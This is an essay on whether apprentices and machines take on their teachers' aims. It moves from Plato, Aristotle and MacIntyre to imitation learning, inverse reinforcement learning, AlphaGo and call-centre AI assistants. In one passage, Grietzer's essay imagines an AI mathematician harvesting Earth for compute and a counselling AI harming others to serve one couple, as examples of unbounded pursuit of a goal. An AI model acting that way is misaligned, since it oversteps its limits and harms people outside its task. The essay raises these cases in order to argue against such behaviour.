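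Yung Wing had much less support of this kind. He had gone to America in 1847 with a missionary and two other pupils, and he became a Christian and an American citizen and married a woman from Connecticut. Yet he decided before he left Yale that young people in China should have the education he had enjoyed, and he spent much of his life trying to provide it. He still wanted to help China, but his idea of what would help had changed so much that Chen Lanbin could hardly see it as loyalty.

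In 1880 the mission ordered Rong Kui home because he had become a Christian. He slipped away from the returning party at Springfield, and Yung secretly offered to pay for his college education. Joseph Twichell, the Hartford minister who arranged it, recorded in his diary that Rong had to repay the money when he could and offer his services to the Chinese government when he finished. Rong went to Yale and then worked for many years at the Chinese legation in Washington.

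## Can a craft be separated from its aims? Plato, Aristotle and MacIntyre

Zhang Zhidong believed that China could use Western techniques for Chinese purposes, and Yan Fu answered that an ox cannot do a horse's work. More than two thousand years earlier, Plato and Aristotle had discussed the more general question of whether knowing a craft commits a person to its usual aim. Their best-known arguments suggest that it does not, since a doctor's knowledge would also serve a poisoner. In 1981 the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued for the other side. He claimed that people who take up an activity only for money or fame miss what is most worth having in it, which nobody can get without honesty, justice and courage.

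### The guard who would make a good thief

In Plato's *Republic*, Polemarchus agrees with Socrates that just people are useful for keeping money safe. Socrates then gets him to accept that whoever is best at preventing a disease is also best able to cause it, and that the best guard of a camp is also best able to steal a march on the enemy. Socrates concludes that a good keeper of anything is also a good thief of it, so the just man, who is good at keeping money, must be good at stealing it.

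Socrates doesn't want Polemarchus to accept this conclusion. Its absurdity suggests that Polemarchus was wrong to treat justice as a skill like guarding. Soon afterwards, Plato has Socrates argue that a just man can no more harm people than heat can chill them. On this view, goodness differs from a skill because people can't use it for opposite purposes.

The comparison between guarding and stealing works better for knowledge than for bodily technique. A night watchman who knows every weak point of a warehouse has most of the information a burglar needs, but he may lack the agility to climb through the skylight.

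Later in the same conversation, Socrates says that a doctor, strictly speaking, seeks the good of his patients, and that when he earns a fee he is practising a second craft, money-making. This seems to tie medicine to its aim, but only through the definition of the word. If medicine is the craft of healing, a doctor who poisons someone is not practising it, though he still knows everything he knew before.

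Aristotle argued in the *Metaphysics* that the same knowledge can serve opposite ends. A hot thing can only heat, but medicine "can produce both disease and health".

1. A craft such as medicine rests on an account of something, in this case of what health is.
2. Anyone who understands the account also knows what would destroy health, because disease is the lack of it.
3. The same knowledge therefore enables a doctor to heal or to harm.
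4. If the knowledge by itself made him act, he would have to do both at once, which is impossible.
5. Something else must decide which he does, and Aristotle calls it "desire or will".

The two uses are not quite equal. Aristotle adds that the account applies to both opposites, "though not in the same way". A medical student who learns what a healthy liver does can work out what would damage it without being taught this separately. Her studies are organized around the aim of healing, and she has to understand that aim to follow them.

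Aristotle's argument shows that a doctor's knowledge does not determine what she wants to do with it, but learning medicine may still change what she wants. She might start medical school indifferent to sick people and come to care about them on the wards, although she could still use everything she had learned to kill. Apprentices may therefore often pick up their masters' purposes, though the argument rules out that they must.

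Aristotle makes a related point in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says that in a craft, someone who errs on purpose is better than someone who errs by accident, but that the reverse is true of practical wisdom, the ability to judge well how to act and live. A baker who underproves a loaf to show her apprentice what one looks like is more skilled than one who does it because she misjudged the dough. But a man who cheats a friend is not excused by the fact that he knew how to be fair.

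A baker who knowingly sells underproved loaves is as skilled as ever, but her customers would be right to go elsewhere, and other bakers might call her a disgrace to the trade. "A good baker" can mean someone who can bake well or someone who can be relied on to do so. Aristotle's remark about deliberate mistakes fits the first meaning, and MacIntyre was more interested in the second.

### Chess for sweets

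MacIntyre based his account of the virtues in *After Virtue* (1981) on what he called practices. He published part of the relevant chapter the same year as an article, *The Nature of the Virtues*. A practice is a complex, cooperative and socially established activity with its own standards of excellence, which partly define it. By trying to meet these standards, people obtain goods that belong to the activity, extend what human beings can achieve and change their ideas of what is worth achieving. He counted chess, football, farming, architecture, physics and painting as practices, but not noughts and crosses, throwing a ball skilfully, planting turnips or laying bricks.

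MacIntyre explains the goods of a practice with the example of a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn chess but badly wants sweets. An adult offers the child 50 cents' worth of sweets for playing once a week and the same again for winning, and plays so that winning is difficult but possible. As long as the child wants only the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. But one day, "so we may hope", he will begin to enjoy the analysis, strategic imagination and competitive intensity of chess. He will then want to play as well as the game demands, and if he cheats he will be defeating only himself.

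Sweets, money, status and fame are external goods of chess. People can always get these in some other way, and usually the more one person has, the less there is for others. The pleasure of a fine combination is an internal good. People can get it only from chess or a very similar game, and they need experience of playing to recognise it. When somebody achieves an internal good, everyone in the practice benefits. MacIntyre's examples are J. M. W. Turner, who changed how artists painted the sea, and the cricketer W. G. Grace, who found a new way to bat.

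MacIntyre then connects these goods with character. His argument can be set out in four steps.

1. Every practice offers goods that people can obtain only by taking part in it.
2. To obtain them, a person has to accept the authority of the best standards so far and admit that his own work falls short.
3. This requires honesty about his faults, justice in judging himself and others, and the courage to take risks.
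4. So someone who lacks these virtues cannot obtain the internal goods, however much money or fame he wins.

If MacIntyre is right, a practice gives its members a reason to become better people as well as more skilful. He repeated the point in *Replies* (2013), writing that people learn to exercise the virtues within practices.

### Where the argument holds and where it gives way

The claim that a practice has goods of its own fits chess better than baking. People bake so that others can eat, and a beautiful method that produced inedible loaves would be a failure. In *Moral Education at Work*, Sinnicks (2017) discusses this objection, which Miller and Hager had made earlier. He concedes that work that serves an outside need differs from games and pure science, but thinks it can still be a practice.

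Critics also asked why MacIntyre counted architecture as a practice but not bricklaying. He answered that people engaged in a practice discover and rediscover what they are aiming at, and that this does not happen in the activities he left out. The distinction is hard to apply to the minarets of Sana'a, where a mason who laid bricks a centimetre off the curve was also making an architectural mistake.

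MacIntyre argues persuasively that beginners must accept that they cannot yet judge well. A new listener who doesn't accept this will never learn to hear Béla Bartók's last quartets. Polanyi made much the same point about apprentices and their masters. But a learner can accept that experts know better without sharing their aims, as a burglar does when he trains under a locksmith.

The step from standards to virtues is weaker, because the honesty that a practice requires can be very narrow. A chess player must be honest with himself about why he lost, but lying to his wife need not hurt his game. MacIntyre would not call him honest, since he holds that nobody can be truthful only on occasion, but this implies that playing chess well requires less than honesty in MacIntyre's sense.

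MacIntyre allows that great violinists can be vicious and great chess players mean-spirited, but says they depend on other people's virtues to keep their practice going. This is plausible, since serious chess would soon end if every player cheated whenever he could. But it means that a practice needs only enough honest members, and a newcomer can benefit from their honesty without sharing it.

Samuel Scheffler objected that it is hardly plausible that a great but vicious chess player gets none of the internal goods of chess. MacIntyre replied that a grandmaster who cares only about winning could get the same satisfaction from any competition he was good at, so that satisfaction is not a good specific to chess. The reply works for this grandmaster, but he is indifferent to chess itself, which is not the same as being vicious. A cruel man who loves a well-played endgame seems to get the internal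 goods of chess, and playing may not make him any less cruel.

The most secure part of MacIntyre's case is therefore that people have to care about an activity to get what is special about it. Whether taking part makes them care is a question of fact, which his imaginary child can't settle. Some real children would come to love chess, while others would stop playing when the sweets ran out. Looking only at those who kept playing could make chess seem better at getting children to care about it than it is.

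A learner who does come to care may not keep his teacher's purposes either. MacIntyre holds that no practice has a goal fixed for all time, because its members change its goals over time. Medieval painters of saints made sacred images without asking whether the face resembled the saint's. Some fifteenth-century Flemish and German painters wanted a likeness, and Rembrandt, in MacIntyre's view, combined the two aims.

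### The poisoner, the forger and the tired doctor

Those who argue about whether skilled people "share the aims" of their craft often conflate three attitudes. A person may *recognise* a standard, meaning she can tell good work from bad. She may *care about meeting it*, so that a fault in her own work bothers her even if nobody else will notice. Or she may *want the end* that the work serves, such as her patients' recovery. Skilled people can have some of these attitudes without the others.

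A doctor who poisons a patient for an inheritance has to recognise medical standards. He needs to know which dose is safe in order to exceed it, and what a natural death looks like in order to imitate one. He may also take pride in his precision. But the standard in medicine also includes the patient's recovery, an end he does not want, and by that measure his work fails completely.

An art forger with perfect taste is a harder case for MacIntyre. She can see what is wrong with a rival's imitation of a seventeenth-century portrait, and she may scrape down her own canvas repeatedly because the light on a sleeve is slightly off, although no buyer would notice. She cares about meeting the standard, and probably gets some of the same pleasure from the brushwork as the original painter did. But she paints to deceive. She also can't take part in the development of painting, which MacIntyre considers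 one of its goods, because any real innovation would give her away.

After twenty-five years, a doctor may no longer care whether her patients recover, yet still recognise a bad prescription at once. She corrects it because she could lose her licence over a mistake. MacIntyre describes a similar soldier, who does what courage requires only because he is well trained or because he fears his own officers more than the enemy.

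For most of the week, nobody could tell this doctor from a devoted colleague. The difference would show in work that no one checks, such as the fortieth scan of a long afternoon, when a faint shadow is easy to miss and nobody would blame her. Over the years she might also stop reading about new treatments, and then she would get worse at recognising good work. A person can keep a skill long after losing its purpose, though perhaps not at its best.

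Someone can also want the end without caring about the standard. A scientist may be so sure of an important truth that he invents data to convince others. In an essay on AI that draws on MacIntyre, Peli Grietzer cites an argument by the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright that scientists who cared only about spreading the truth would predictably do this. An apprentice who learned only her master's purpose might therefore be more dangerous than one who learned only his scruples.

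The poisoner, the forger, the tired doctor and the fraudulent scientist all have to recognise the standards of their fields, or they would fail. Caring about a standard probably matters most during training, when a learner has to redo work that already looks good enough. Even then, she may care out of vanity or fear of her teacher. The four examples give no reason to think that a person must want a skill's usual end to learn it. But they are imagined cases, so they don't show how common such people are, and most doctors presumably do want their patients to recover.

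### Practices that do harm

Torturers can also have demanding standards. An experienced one might teach recruits, correct their mistakes and despise clumsy work. Critics of MacIntyre therefore asked whether torture is a practice, and whether the qualities that make someone good at it would have to count as virtues.

MacIntyre replied that some practices may be evil, though he was not convinced that any are, and he did not believe that torture met his definition of a practice. He preferred not to rest his case on these doubts, because ordinary practices can plainly lead to evil too. A painter may neglect his family for his work. Courage can sustain injustice, and loyalty can strengthen a murderous army. Calling something a practice therefore does not imply approval of everything its members do.

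MacIntyre thought that people could criticise a practice by appealing to a virtue or to moral law. Someone who has learned what justice is from judging other people's work fairly may notice that the practice treats outsiders unjustly. To illustrate the role of moral law, he imagines people founding a school or a hospital together. They would need to praise the qualities that help the project, but also forbid acts that destroy the community, such as killing the innocent, theft and betrayal. A brave and modest man may still commit murder, and his bravery does not make the murder any less of an offence.

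MacIntyre later added that a quality is a virtue only if it also contributes to a good life as a whole and fits into a tradition of seeking the good. The leader of a wilderness expedition may need to be ruthless to keep everybody alive, but the same ruthlessness would ruin a family, so by this test it is not a virtue.

This is a reasonable defence of his theory of virtue, but it implies a limit to what apprenticeship can teach. If a practice can do harm, a learner can absorb its standards thoroughly and come to love its internal goods without acquiring decent aims. She has to get those elsewhere, or at least check what she has learned against something outside the practice.

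MacIntyre also distinguishes practices, such as medicine, from the institutions that house them, such as hospitals. No practice survives for long without an institution, but institutions have to acquire money and distribute power, and their need for these external goods constantly threatens the practice. In the American supermarkets that kept apprentice butchers at the wrapping machine, for example, the cutters may have cared about good butchery, but the managers who decided where apprentices worked had other concerns. *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics*, an essay in The New Atlantis, applies the same point to people who build AI, arguing that their personal virtues will not be enough unless well-ordered institutions support their work.

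### Is honesty itself a skill?

Socrates' joke about the just man who steals depends on treating justice as a skill. Some philosophers still think that virtues are skills, or very similar to them. If they are right, people might learn to be honest much as they learn to bake, by practising under someone who does it well.

In *Virtue as a skill* (1995), Julia Annas defends the idea that virtue is a skill. She argues that ancient philosophers were interested in skill because an expert understands the principles of her field and can reflect on whether a particular action is justified, and that they did not mean virtue is an unreflective habit. Annas contrasts this view with modern theories such as MacIntyre's, which stress the traditions in which people learn the virtues and put less weight on being able to justify them.

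Other philosophers accept a looser connection between virtue and skill. Stichter, in *Virtues as Skills in Virtue Epistemology*, contrasts Annas with Linda Zagzebski, who thinks that virtues go together with skills but are not skills themselves. A compassionate person, for example, needs to know how to comfort somebody, but someone could know how to do that without being compassionate.

Matt Stichter agrees with Annas that virtues are skills but disagrees with her about what a skill is. He argues that Aristotle rejected Socrates' picture of skill, in which experts can give reasons, not the comparison between virtue and skill. Polanyi's examples support Stichter on skill in general, since a baker can judge dough superbly without being able to explain how. Virtue may be different, because we would hesitate to call a judge just if she could give no reason at all for her sentences, even if they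 were usually fair.

Aristotle's remark about deliberate mistakes is a problem for anyone who thinks virtues are skills. A skilled archer can miss on purpose and lose none of her skill, but a person who deliberately acts unjustly seems less just for it. In Plato's *Lesser Hippias*, Socrates follows the comparison between virtue and skill to the conclusion that the good man is the one who does wrong on purpose, if there is such a man, and then admits he cannot accept it.

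A defender can reply that virtue is a skill together with a commitment to use it well. An honest person knows how to tell a painful truth without being cruel and is also determined not to lie. This seems right, but a con man could learn tact from her and use it to sound sincere. If masters teach honesty along with a trade, they have to pass on the commitment as well as the tact. An apprentice could learn both from the same person during the same years, but could also learn only one.

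### Doing mathematics mathematically

Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient, proposes MacIntyre's practices as a model for how AI systems should make decisions. He argues that a good mathematician tries to advance mathematics *by doing it well*, rather than by whatever means would produce the most excellent mathematics. Grietzer generalises this into a formula, "promote x x-ingly", so that an agent who values honesty promotes it only by honest means. In his first sketch of how this could work, an agent gives each action one score for how honest it is, say out of 10, and a smaller one for how much honesty it will lead to later, say out of 3. A frank answer might score 9 + 1 = 10, and a slightly less frank one that builds trust might score 8 + 2.5 = 10.5, so the agent would prefer the second. But a lie that would guarantee honesty for ever after could score no more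 than 1 + 3 = 4.

Grietzer is proposing what to aim for in training, and he reports no experiment in which a system learned to act this way. He also finds it hard to decide which actions belong to a practice. It is unclear whether a human mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen or takes the bus to her office. An AI mathematician might open a programming tool or search for new papers, and Grietzer asks whether it would still be doing mathematics "when it harvests Earth for compute". He thinks that practices may have natural boundaries that exclude this, but that they also depend on supporting work, such as finding resources, which needs its own standards. Without such standards, a marriage-counselling AI devoted to one couple might harm everybody else to help them, so he wants the system to be kind and honest in everything it does. An apprentice mathematician has usually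 learned something about kindness and honesty before she starts on mathematics.

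## Teaching a machine by demonstration: what is copied and what must be guessed

Nobody can directly observe whether an apprentice has adopted her master's purposes. Machines are easier to examine because the engineers who train them must specify exactly what they should take from a teacher. Engineers often start with demonstrations, which are recordings of the situations a person met while doing a task and what he did in each one. They have trained machines this way since at least 1964. Some methods copy the demonstrator's actions, and others are meant to infer his goal.

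### Copying the choices

Behaviour cloning trains a machine to predict and repeat what the demonstrator did in each situation. Let *s* be a situation, *a* an action and π(*a* | *s*) the probability that the machine takes action *a* in situation *s*. Engineers call the full set of these probabilities a policy. If a recording contains *n* moments, they choose the policy that makes

log π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) + log π(*a*₂ | *s*₂) + … + log π(*a*ₙ | *s*ₙ)

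as large as possible. The sum grows when the policy gives a higher probability to something the demonstrator actually did.

Suppose a driver meets four amber lights, brakes at three and drives through one. A clone, meaning a program trained to copy him, is fitted by choosing its probability of braking, *p*, to maximize the log-likelihood of what he did. This is 3 log *p* + log(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 3/4. *Imitation Learning with a Value-Based Prior* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) gives the general rule that the clone should take each action as often as the mentor took it in that situation. Even if the driver went through the fourth light only because he was looking at his phone, the clone will still drive through a quarter of amber lights, because the formula has no term for what he was trying to do.

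In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, the programmer states a goal mathematically with a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The best policy is the one that collects the most reward. In imitation, as Syed and Schapire point out, the best policy is the mentor's by definition. They combine the two approaches by adding *αV*(π) to the formula for imitation, where *V*(π) is the reward a policy would collect and *α* is the weight given to it. They wanted to train automated telephone agents, and suggest giving higher rewards as a call gets closer to its end, because customers and operators both want to finish. The purpose this adds to the formula comes from the programmers, not from the recorded calls.

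### Guessing the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour the goal that would explain it. The best-known early method comes from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), which began from a problem Polanyi would have recognised. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but did not believe they could write down exactly how a good driver trades off speed, following distance, lane changes and so on. It would be easier to show a machine some driving and let it find the trade-off.

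They assume that the driver's goal is a weighted sum of features that the programmer has listed, such as being in the right-hand lane or hitting another car. A policy's score is then

*w*₁*μ*₁ + *w*₂*μ*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*μ*ₖ,

where each *μ* is how much of a feature the policy can be expected to accumulate (with later moments counting slightly less) and each *w* is how much the driver cares about it. The machine can measure the driver's *μ*s from the recording but does not have his *w*s. It looks for them as follows.

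1. Start with any policy and work out its *μ*s.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is very small.
4. Otherwise, work out the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

When the process stops, the machine can mix the policies on its list so that their *μ*s nearly match the expert's. The mixture then scores nearly as well as the expert under *any* weights, including his real ones. If the machine and the expert both spend 60 per cent of the time in the right-hand lane and never crash, they score the same whether he likes that lane or only fears a fine. Abbeel and Ng therefore promise only that the machine will perform nearly as well as the expert, and say that their method may never recover his true reward function.

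To test the method, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, always faster than the traffic. In the "nice" style he put avoiding collisions first, and in the "nasty" style he hit as many cars as he could. The machine reproduced every style, though a person chose which of its policies to keep. In the nasty style, the researcher was in collision about 12 per cent of the time and the machine about 13 per cent.

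Two other styles are more revealing. In one, the driver stayed off the road on the right and came back to hit cars. In the other, he kept to the middle lane and ignored the other cars. He was in collision 6 per cent of the time in both. For the first style, the method gave collisions the largest positive weight that Abbeel and Ng report. For the second, it gave collisions a weight close to zero and the middle lane a large one. It distinguished a driver who sought collisions from one who didn't care about them, although their theory did not guarantee that the weights would make sense.

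Even so, the demonstrator presumably had nothing against other cars. He tried to hit them for two minutes because he wanted to test an algorithm. No weight on lanes and collisions could represent that reason, because it was not among the features.

### Two reasons for walking round a rug

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had already described a more general difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good.

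Suppose a man crosses a room by a five-step detour instead of a three-step path across a rug. Each step counts as −1 point for him. He may want to keep the rug clean, so that treading on it counts as another −4 (goal A). Or he may not care about the rug but enjoy the view from the detour, which counts as +3 (goal B).

| | Detour | Short path with the rug | Short path without the rug |
|---|---|---|---|
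| Goal A: spare the rug | −5 | −7 | −3 |
| Goal B: enjoy the view | −2 | −3 | −3 |

Walking round the rug scores higher than walking across it under both goals, so we could not tell which goal he has even if we watched him cross the room a thousand times. If somebody takes the rug away, a machine with goal A, sparing the rug, switches to the short path, while a machine with goal B, enjoying the view, keeps taking the detour. A clone has seen only detours, so it will most likely keep taking the detour too, although it has neither goal.

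Many other goals would also explain the detour. If avoiding the rug is worth *c* to him and the view is worth *b*, he takes the detour whenever *b* + *c* is greater than 2, so he may care a little about both. Watching him with the rug gone would narrow this down. If he then takes the short path, *b* must be less than 2, so the rug must have mattered to him. An apprentice's move to her own shop is a similar test.

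Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives the machine a definite answer, but the demonstrator's real goal may be different.

### When the demonstrator may be irrational

The reasoning about the rug assumes that the man picks the route with the higher score. People make mistakes, so many researchers assume instead that he picks each route with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. Under goal A he would then tread on the rug in about 12 of 100 crossings, and under goal B in about 27. But an observer can infer only the total *b* + *c* from how often he treads on it, not his goal. If treading on the rug lowered his score by 3 instead of 4, he would do it exactly as often as a man who liked the view.

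In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer about a person's goals from his behaviour without assuming anything about how rational he is. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns his goals into actions and includes all his biases. The observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. For any behaviour and *any* reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that function.

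Imagine a man whose scores are those of goal A with the signs reversed. He enjoys every step and enjoys treading on rugs, so the detour scores 5 and the path across the rug scores 7. But he always picks the lower score, so he takes the detour. Without the rug, the short path scores only 3, so he takes that. He behaves exactly like the man who wants to spare the rug, though he wants the opposite. This is true in every room, so an observer can't tell the two men apart by moving the furniture.

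Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. By that measure, the theory that the man is perverse is hardly more complicated than the ordinary one, although most people would dismiss it as needlessly complicated. Reversing the goal and the planner takes only a couple of minus signs. An even simpler theory is that the man has no goals and just does what he does. Every theory has to contain enough information to produce his behaviour, so none can be much shorter than that one.

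A theory that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full theory would have to specify the strength of the effect for each good. This part of the case is argued rather than proved, and the whole result assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

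The result means that an observer can work out what people want only if he brings assumptions about how they pursue their goals, and he cannot get those assumptions from watching them. People share such assumptions, so an apprentice baker takes it for granted that her master wants the bread to turn out well. She can also ask him, though an apprentice in Sana'a may not be able to. Engineers can build similar assumptions into a machine, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few will be enough.

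More ordinary mistakes are harder to rule out. Suppose the man keeps walking round out of habit for a week after the rug has gone. A machine that assumes he is nearly rational will conclude that he prefers that route. The rulings of the judges who took Manne's economics course are ambiguous in the same way, because either a new belief or a new goal could explain them.

### The brake light

A clone can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour without having the right goal, but it may still base its choices on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone trained with the dashboard in view can predict the driver's braking very well from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, when a pedestrian appears, the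 light is off, so the clone drives on. A clone trained without the dashboard in view has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and it drives better.

People usually go on doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a clone can closely match a recording of a driver by always repeating the previous action. If the driver starts or stops braking at 20 of the recording's 1,000 moments, such a clone is right 98 per cent of the time. But if it starts driving without braking, it will never brake.

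De Haan and colleagues tested this on two standard control tasks and three Atari video games. They gave some clones an extra input, the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. These clones needed far more demonstrations to match the others' performance, or never matched it. In the table-tennis game Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better than the other clones did on recordings they had not seen, yet scored worse when they played.

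The researchers had added the misleading number themselves, but they found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues that had no such addition. Simulated cars that received a record of their own recent path predicted the demonstrations better than cars without one, but when driving, they covered little more than half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, though both figures varied widely).

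Children who over-imitate copy a useless step along with the useful ones, so they still get the sticker. A clone that brakes in response to the brake light has failed to copy the useful part, but it still scores high on prediction, so the failure is easy to miss. An examiner who compared an apprentice's choices with her master's, case by case, could miss the same kind of failure.

De Haan and colleagues correct the fault by training a single clone that can ignore any chosen set of inputs. They then work out which set to ignore, either by asking the expert what he would do in selected situations or by letting the clone act and looking at its score. Letting the clone act gave better final results, and asking the expert did not help in the Atari games. The more successful method therefore relied on a score, which represents a goal that somebody supplied separately from the demonstrations.

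*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a method that uses only recordings to correct clones that repeat their own last action. Recordings are enough because the researchers already know which cue is misleading. Inferring a goal does not prevent reliance on misleading cues. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports that reward functions robots learned from people's preferences between pairs of examples also relied on the wrong cues, even with large numbers of comparisons.

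Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, still call this family of failures "a standing hazard" of imitation learning. They note that some researchers instead attribute the failures to a clone's small errors, which lead it into situations the demonstrator never met. Under either explanation, the machine matches its teacher on the recordings but fails when it has to act.

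### A mentor with another goal

A learner can also use a demonstrator without copying his choices or guessing his goals. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (Price and Boutilier, 2003), the learner has a reward function of its own from the start. It lacks knowledge of how the world responds to actions, and it gets some of this by watching a mentor. It does not even see what the mentor does, only where he ends up. Price and Boutilier estimate the value of each place *s* as

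*V*(*s*) = *R*(*s*) + *γ* × (the larger of *O* and *M*).

Here *R* is the learner's own reward; the formula does not include the mentor's. *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *O* is the average value of the places the learner expects to reach by its best known action, and *M* is the average value of the places the mentor reaches from *s*.

Suppose a cleaning robot is rewarded only for reaching its charger, so the charging room is worth 10 to it and the other rooms are worth 0. From the hall, its own best action has taken it to the charging room half the time. It has also seen a delivery robot get there from the hall nine times out of ten, because parcels belong on a shelf in that room. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.9, the hall is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 based on the cleaning robot's own experience, but 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 if it can do what the other robot did. It therefore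 has good reason to try out its actions in the hall until it finds the right one, but it does not adopt the delivery robot's goal of delivering parcels.

Price and Boutilier compared learners with and without a mentor in simulated mazes. In one maze, a dangerous shortcut led towards the learner's goal, and any slip sent the learner back to the start. The mentor used the shortcut on the way to somewhere else. Both groups of learners first found a long, safe route. Those with a mentor then also discovered the shortcut, and reached their goal almost twice as often as those without.

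The learner takes a little more from the mentor than facts about the maze. It also recalculates the value of each place the mentor passes through, using the mentor's route as a hint about which places deserve attention. This helps most when the two have similar goals. The method can fail if they have different abilities, because the learner may keep returning to a spot that only the mentor can get past. Price and Boutilier added a test that makes the learner give up on moves it cannot reproduce.

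Ikuko Tanaka learned from the hotel baker in much the same way, for a purpose of her own. Since even a simple program can do this, a learner doesn't have to adopt the teacher's aims. An apprentice may still adopt them, but only someone who already has a goal can learn in this selective way. The cleaning robot would have gained nothing from watching if nobody had given it a reward function.

### Go with and without human games

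The board game Go let researchers measure how much a machine gains from human examples. The company DeepMind began training its program AlphaGo with behaviour cloning. It trained a network on 30 million positions from games people had played online, until the network predicted 57 per cent of the human moves in games it had not seen. DeepMind then improved the network by reinforcement learning, with winning as the reward. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles.

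*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. Starting with random moves, it played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

The two programs also differed in design, so this score alone doesn't show that human examples were a handicap. Silver and colleagues therefore trained another network, with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did and at first also played better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Training a network to predict human moves doesn't reward it for finding better ones.

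Before each move, AlphaGo Zero searched through many possible continuations and usually found a stronger move than its network would have chosen without searching. Its makers trained the network to predict the search's choices, with a formula that closely resembles behaviour cloning. So most of the training was still imitation, but of a teacher that usually played slightly better than the network and aimed only at winning.

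The program rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later chose previously unknown variations more often. It learned late in its training about "ladders", a way of capturing stones that human beginners learn early. The professionals' standards were therefore partly discoveries about the game, which anyone who played enough might make, and partly habits that better play could replace. But self-play would not have taught the program customs such as bowing to an opponent, which do not help win games.

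This kind of training needs a goal that a program can check and a setting where failure does no harm. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a computer can play millions of games in a few days. A baker can't underprove millions of loaves to learn the craft, and there is no rule a machine could use to check whether the town would accept a loaf.

### Starting from examples and improving by trial

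Developers of current language models combine the two kinds of training. They first train a model to predict text that people wrote, which is behaviour cloning with the next piece of text as the action. Later they have it attempt mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward the correct ones.

The human examples make the later trial and error practical. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a model chooses each one at random from 20 possibilities. It would succeed about once in ten trillion attempts, so training would have almost nothing to reward. If copying people has taught it to get each step right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, and training can reward those successes. The model could then become better at such problems than the people it copied.

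Robots use both kinds of training too, but their mistakes have more serious consequences. Guo and colleagues explain that today's robot models learn broad movements well from recorded examples but tend to fail in the last few millimetres, for instance when fitting a plug into a socket. Some groups use trial and error to correct this, and one method combines training on demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts. But experimenting with a real robot is risky and takes up staff time, and a good reward function for delicate contact is hard to write.

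Guo and colleagues therefore went back to imitation for this last part. A person takes over whenever the robot is about to fail, and a small extra module learns the difference between what the person did and what the robot's main model would have done. If the model would move the gripper 5 millimetres and the person moves it 7, the module should learn to add 2. The obvious design also gives the module the model's planned 5 as an input, which lets it fit the data just as well by predicting the person's 7 directly and subtracting the 5. The module then makes no use of what the main model has learned, and has to learn the whole movement from a few examples.

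With the planned movement hidden from the module, two hours of human corrections raised the success rate at inserting a plug from 10 to 53 per cent. A rival method that used such corrections in trial-and-error learning did worse. Trial and error therefore does not always beat copying, even on a task where success is easy to see.

A reward also covers only what its designer checks. Rewarding a language model for every correct answer discourages human habits that lead to wrong ones, but it doesn't discourage turns of phrase or attitudes to the reader that the model picked up from human text and that don't affect the answer.

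## Recording experts at work: a call centre and a laboratory

A program can check who won a game of Go much more easily than it can check whether someone calmed an angry customer or shook a test tube correctly. Companies that want machines to do or teach such work therefore record people who are good at it. Fortune (2026) reports that Interloom, a start-up in Munich, raised $16.5 million to capture the unwritten knowledge that AI systems need for office work. Whoever sets up such a project chooses which people to record, and so decides what counts as good work.

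### Copying the best support agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a company that sells business software to small American firms. The agents, most of whom worked in the Philippines, answered customers' questions by typed chat. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, and the agent spent most of it finding out what was wrong. The best agents asked more questions before suggesting anything, which took longer at first but kept them from solving the wrong problem.

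In 2020 the company began giving agents an assistant built on the language model GPT-3. A second company had fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on past chats and their outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. It gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Suppose in ten chats about a login problem, two top agents begin with a question and eight other agents begin with the usual fix. A program that copies them all equally will begin with a question 20 per cent of the time. If each top agent's chat counts four times, the program will do so half the time, because those two chats now count as 8 out of 16. The program can learn to ask the question without anyone explaining why it helps or noticing that the top agents ask it.

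The developers then trained the model to prefer replies that expressed empathy and gave the right technical documents, and to avoid unprofessional language. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap". Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average followed 38 per cent of them.

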